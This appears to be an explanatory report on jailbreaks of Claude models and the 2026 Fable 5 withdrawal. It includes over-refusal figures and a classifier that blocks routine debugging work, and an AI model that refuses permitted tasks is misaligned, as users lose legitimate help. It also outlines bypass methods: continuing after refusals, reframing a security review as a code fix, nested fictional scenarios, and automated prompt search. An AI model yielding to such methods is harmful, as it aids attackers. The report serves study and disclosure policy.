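*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) compared static and automated attacks on Claude. It used 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, from fraud to malware, and counted a jailbreak only if at least four of five AI judges from different companies agreed that the answer was harmful. Static disguises such as ciphers and role play worked in 0.17% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.04% of attempts on Claude Fable 5. An automated attacker that explored many versions of a prompt, keeping the promising ones and dropping the rest, succeeded on 8.5% and 5.0% of the requests, respectively. The static and automated rates are not directly comparable because the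 automated attacker tried many prompts per request, but it usually needed only one or two rounds of revision.

Fable 5 did better than Opus 4.8 largely because it often gave no reply at all. Fable 5 answered in 56% of the searches, while Opus 4.8 answered in 91%. When Franco counted only the prompts that got an answer, the adaptive attack succeeded about equally often on both models (9.7% and 10.1%).

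### Results less favourable to Claude

The clearest result against Claude comes from August 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of each other's models. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 resisted less well than OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini. In Anthropic's simulations of misuse, however, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 went along with harmful requests more readily than Claude did. Each company had relaxed some of its external safeguards for the exercise, so the results mostly reflect refusal training and do not show how the complete systems compared. All of the models tested are now old.

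Claude's good results in FAR.AI's test, which covered the domains in which developers have invested most, may not hold elsewhere. Franco found that one-shot persuasion, which rewords a request once without using the model's replies, worked on 7.6% of all requests to Claude Fable 5.1 but only 0.4% of those to Fable 5. It worked on 45.6% of the requests to Fable 5.1 about psychological manipulation. Franco had switched to a different attacking model before testing Fable 5.1, which may explain part of the difference between the two versions. Franco tested no rival models, so the study doesn't show whether GPT or Gemini would have done better on the same requests.

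Over-refusal is harder to compare. Gray Swan measured it in the 2025 contest, but its published ranking uses only successful attacks. Anthropic gives figures for its own models working as coding agents, without the extra safeguards that may apply in normal use. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 92.4% of malicious requests, the most of four Claude models, but helped with only 91.6% of legitimate security tasks. Opus 5 refused 89.0% of the malicious requests and helped with 99.8% of the legitimate tasks. A ranking based only on refusals of malicious requests would put Sonnet 5 first, even though it refused or failed far more legitimate tasks than Opus 5.

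## Public jailbreakers and the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

Much of what the public hears about jailbreaks comes from people who post their results online. The best known is Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous hacker who has announced jailbreaks of every major developer's models, often within days of release. In a 2024 interview with VentureBeat, Pliny said the aim was to make people aware of what current models can do and persuade them that guardrails are mostly futile. Because Pliny does this with all the developers, an announced jailbreak of Claude is not evidence that Claude is weaker than its rivals.

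An apparent success may also not be a jailbreak. During Anthropic's public challenge in February 2025, VentureBeat reported that a fault in the contest's interface had let Pliny and others advance through the levels without getting past the safeguards.

### Fable 5's launch and Pliny's claim

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Its classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy Fable 5's abilities into a competing model. When they flag a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead and the user gets a notice.

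At launch, Anthropic reported that an external bounty programme had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing. The company defined the term narrowly, as a prompt, script or program that lets someone use the model as if it had no safeguards. One outside partner also tried harmful hacking requests with 30 public jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of the requests.

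The UK AI Security Institute got further, and Anthropic acknowledged that it had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank CNAS, reports from the model's system card that the institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to long agentic tasks within days. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the company's cybersecurity safeguards as extremely difficult, though not impossible, to break.

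0DIN, a company that pays researchers for jailbreaks, ran its catalogue of known techniques against Fable 5 on the first day. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that 11 worked, compared with 91 on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. The trend favours Anthropic, but 11 is a minimum because 0DIN had to stop early when Anthropic suspended access. Hall does not give the size of the catalogue or say what subjects the 11 successful jailbreaks covered. 0DIN also sells a scanner for this kind of testing.

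Pliny announced a jailbreak within two days of the launch. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Pliny credited a method that used several AI agents. Pliny posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation, along with what was supposedly Fable 5's system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model.

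Anthropic denied that this was a jailbreak of its safety systems. It told SecurityWeek that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information. Pliny had got the model to continue after it refused, a weakness Anthropic said nearly all language models share. Overcoming those refusals does not disable the classifiers. Anthropic reviewed recent use and found no sign that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to produce truly dangerous content.

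Part of this disagreement is about what counts as a jailbreak. Anthropic's spokesperson reserved the term for methods that defeat the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. But refusal training is also a safeguard, and by June 30 Anthropic was using a broader definition that included minor jailbreaks. It classed every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported so far as minor. The distinction matters most for psychological manipulation, which is not among the subjects Anthropic listed for the new classifiers.

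### What screenshots can establish

A screenshot usually can't show which model wrote the text. This matters for Fable 5 because Opus 4.8 answers the flagged requests, and a cropped image may leave out the notice. A screenshot also doesn't show how many attempts failed, whether the method works a second time, or whether the answer is correct. A wrong chemical procedure can look as convincing as a right one to someone who isn't a chemist. The screenshots came with no independent check like the panel of judges in Franco's study.

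Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's rebuttal either. The company keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, so it was well placed to find out which model had produced each answer, but it gave SecurityWeek only a summary of its conclusions. Pliny's posts are reasonable evidence that persistence could overcome some of Fable 5's refusals, but weak evidence that the classifiers failed on weapons or serious hacking. The supposed system prompt adds little to this evidence, since Anthropic publishes its system prompts and does not treat their disclosure as a security risk.

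In *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, Schneier (2026) accepted that someone had bypassed the restriction on cyberattacks. By then, a second, more consequential claim was also circulating.

### The Amazon report and the export controls

Hall blames Pliny's post for the withdrawal of Fable 5, but Anthropic traces it to a separate report by researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reconstructs the events from unnamed sources. Amazon called administration officials on the evening of Thursday, June 11, and at least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m., according to a source at Anthropic, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take down both Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

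The formal order arrived that afternoon and barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Willison (2026), in *15 posts tagged “jailbreaking”*, recorded the cutoff with a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting every minute until it stopped working at 9:59 p.m. Eastern time. CNAS describes the order as the first use of export controls to restrict an AI model. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Anthropic called the matter a misunderstanding.

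The government was concerned that the technique gave access to parts of Mythos's hacking ability that threatened national security. An administration official told Axios that other models were not a comparable threat because they did not surpass Mythos's level. That may explain why GPT-5.5 was not withdrawn, even though the UK institute's universal jailbreak of it was a broader result. Anthropic's attitude also seems to have mattered. A source familiar with the government's thinking accused the company of overconfidence and said the government would never have issued the order if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access.

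Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and built Microsoft's first bug bounty programme, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request. She said Anthropic was not paying her. In a post that Willison quotes, she explains that the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code with planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems, but it complied when they asked it to fix the code. They then turned the output into scripts for testing the repairs, in several manual steps.

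Moussouris accepted that the bypass was easy. According to Fortune (2026), she argued that Fable 5's value to defenders outweighed the risk of attackers using the technique. Programmers need a model that can find a flaw, repair it and test the repair, and she thinks no developer can remove that ability without making the model worse at fixing software. She told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with the report's contents.

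Anthropic then tested other models and found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. All eight models that Anthropic tried could reproduce that code, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5.

These results are good evidence that the Amazon researchers had not obtained anything rare. But weaker models can find the same flaws, so the results don't show whether the technique could have got Fable 5 to find a difficult, unknown one, and Anthropic mentions no test of that in its account. The exploit code may well have been defensive, since a script that proves a repair works often has to trigger the original flaw. It is still awkward for Anthropic, which lists exploit development as high-risk in its published rules for Fable 5 and says that it blocks the automatic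 generation of exploits.

### The demand for a model nobody can jailbreak

While the controls were in force, White House officials wanted Anthropic to make Fable completely resistant to jailbreaks before they would approve its release, according to a WIRED report relayed by Park (2026) in *White House Demands Anthropic Stop All Jailbreaks. Experts Say No*. Park mistakenly treats the model as not yet released, so the exact terms are uncertain. An Axios report that Willison quotes was vaguer, presenting a guarantee against jailbreaks as one option and a change in Anthropic's attitude as another.

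Security experts replied that nobody can meet such a demand. A tester who fails to find a jailbreak has not proved that none exists. CNAS adds that a model learns the boundary between allowed and forbidden requests from a limited set of examples, so its version of the boundary is always approximate, and an attacker can search for the places where it is wrong. Better training data makes those places harder to find but does not remove them all.

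The government lifted the controls on June 30 without any such guarantee. In its announcement that day, Anthropic still called full resistance "probably impossible" and predicted that people would find more jailbreaks of its models.

### The terms of the return

Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new classifier that Anthropic says blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. The figure covers only that technique, not variations on it. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, as before.

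The new classifier raises more false alarms in routine coding and debugging. Anthropic's rules class debugging and the repair of simple flaws as benign, so the classifier partly affects people doing work the company wants to allow. Moussouris had warned about this trade-off. Users now get a weaker model for some ordinary repairs so that Fable 5 will no longer do something that, according to Anthropic, many other models can do.

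Anthropic also reports that researchers at CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic's summary is accurate, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards in place when the government issued its order.

Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. An executive order earlier in June had made government testing voluntary and avoided a licensing system. One person told Axios that the controls had still created a licensing system in practice, because companies would not want to defy the White House.

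### A scale for severity

The dispute lasted as long as it did partly because there was no agreed way to rate a jailbreak's severity. After the model returned, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from 0 (informational) through low, medium and high to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

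An assessor scores a jailbreak on four criteria and adds up the scores to get a provisional level. Anthropic can raise that level, for example if there is no quick way to fix the problem, but can't lower it. If a jailbreak gives attackers nothing beyond the tools they already have, it scores zero on the capability gain criterion, the scoring stops, and the jailbreak is at level 0.

The table applies the criteria to the Amazon report, using the descriptions by Anthropic and Moussouris.

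| Criterion | What raises the score | The Amazon report |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The output takes attackers beyond existing tools | No gain, since weaker models could do the same |
| Breadth | The technique works on many targets or kinds of attack | It worked on several flaws |
| Ease of weaponization | Turning the technique into an attack takes little effort or skill | A simple request, followed by manual work |
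| Discoverability | The technique is public or easy to find | Very easy to find |

On this reading, the report is at level 0 because it scores zero in the first row, although it would score points on the other criteria. The government was worried about what the technique might unlock in a Mythos-level model, while Anthropic scores what the researchers actually obtained. An assessor who thought the technique could also uncover flaws that other models can't find would have to score the first row above zero, and the other criteria would then raise the level.

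The baseline also changes over time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. Anthropic assumes that no other tool could have found the flaw then, so a jailbreak that led a model to discover it would have been serious. The same jailbreak today would be at level 0, since every security scanner detects the flaw. This makes sense as a measure of present danger, but a developer's score can improve because its rivals' models have become more capable.

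Anthropic wrote the draft just after losing its most important product for more than two weeks over a jailbreak it considered trivial, and the rule about capability gain supports its side of that argument. The rule is still defensible, because a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new does little harm. CNAS had proposed its own scale, also with four criteria, a few days before Fable 5 returned. One criterion is how dangerous the unlocked content is and whether people could get it elsewhere, but a low score there does not end the assessment. CNAS would also have CAISI and the National Security Agency, rather than the developer, reproduce each jailbreak and judge its severity.

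### Where to report a jailbreak

Someone who finds a serious jailbreak can publish it, report it privately or keep it secret. Publishing it immediately lets criminals use it before the developer has a fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that private reporting also works badly. Both have a stake in this, since Rich Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks to developers and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, the group behind the leaderboard on which Fable 5 did well.

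They found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer any concrete way to report jailbreaks. For CBRN weapons, both companies require researchers to join a bounty programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Under Anthropic's agreement, participants need the company's consent to discuss even jailbreaks it has already fixed. The developers also grade the reports themselves, using rules that researchers cannot see, and they have a commercial reason to grade them low. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google says that such a programme is unsuitable because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. When Barton-Cooper sent xAI a universal jailbreak in October 2025, with evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, the company sent only an automated reply.

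The Fable 5 dispute led Anthropic to improve how it handles reports of one kind of jailbreak, those that get the model to help with hacking. Researchers can now report them without signing a non-disclosure agreement. They can publish their findings once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and they can warn other developers whose models are affected. Anthropic does not pay for these reports, and it has not extended the same terms to jailbreaks involving CBRN weapons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, reasoning that weapons jailbreaks are no less dangerous.

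They want an independent clearinghouse that would receive reports, grade them by a common standard, alert every affected developer and allow publication after a limited delay. They would model it on CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. CERT/CC has already handled some jailbreaks, including Inception, which uses nested fictional scenarios and, according to a CERT/CC advisory, worked with the same wording on Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and several other services.

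Coordination does not guarantee a lasting fix. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek summary of an IEEE Spectrum article, reports that the researcher behind Inception retested it on Claude shortly before Anthropic's stock market launch and found that the same prompts still worked. Anthropic had marked the problem as resolved, and the researcher says the company did not answer further emails. This is one person's account, but the technique has been public for some time and should be easier for a developer to block than a new one.

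On July 24, 2026, Pliny claimed to have a technique that works on every major developer's models but withheld the details. Inception shows that a single technique can affect many developers at once, so the claim is plausible. No developer appears to have publicly confirmed or replied to it, and Pliny does not appear to have released the method since. Secrecy keeps the technique from criminals, but it also leaves outsiders with even less to examine than a set of screenshots. In the same month, researchers from MIT, Stanford and other universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws straight to CERT/CC. Pliny could use it to report the technique to all the affected developers without publishing it, though the developers would have to agree to take part.
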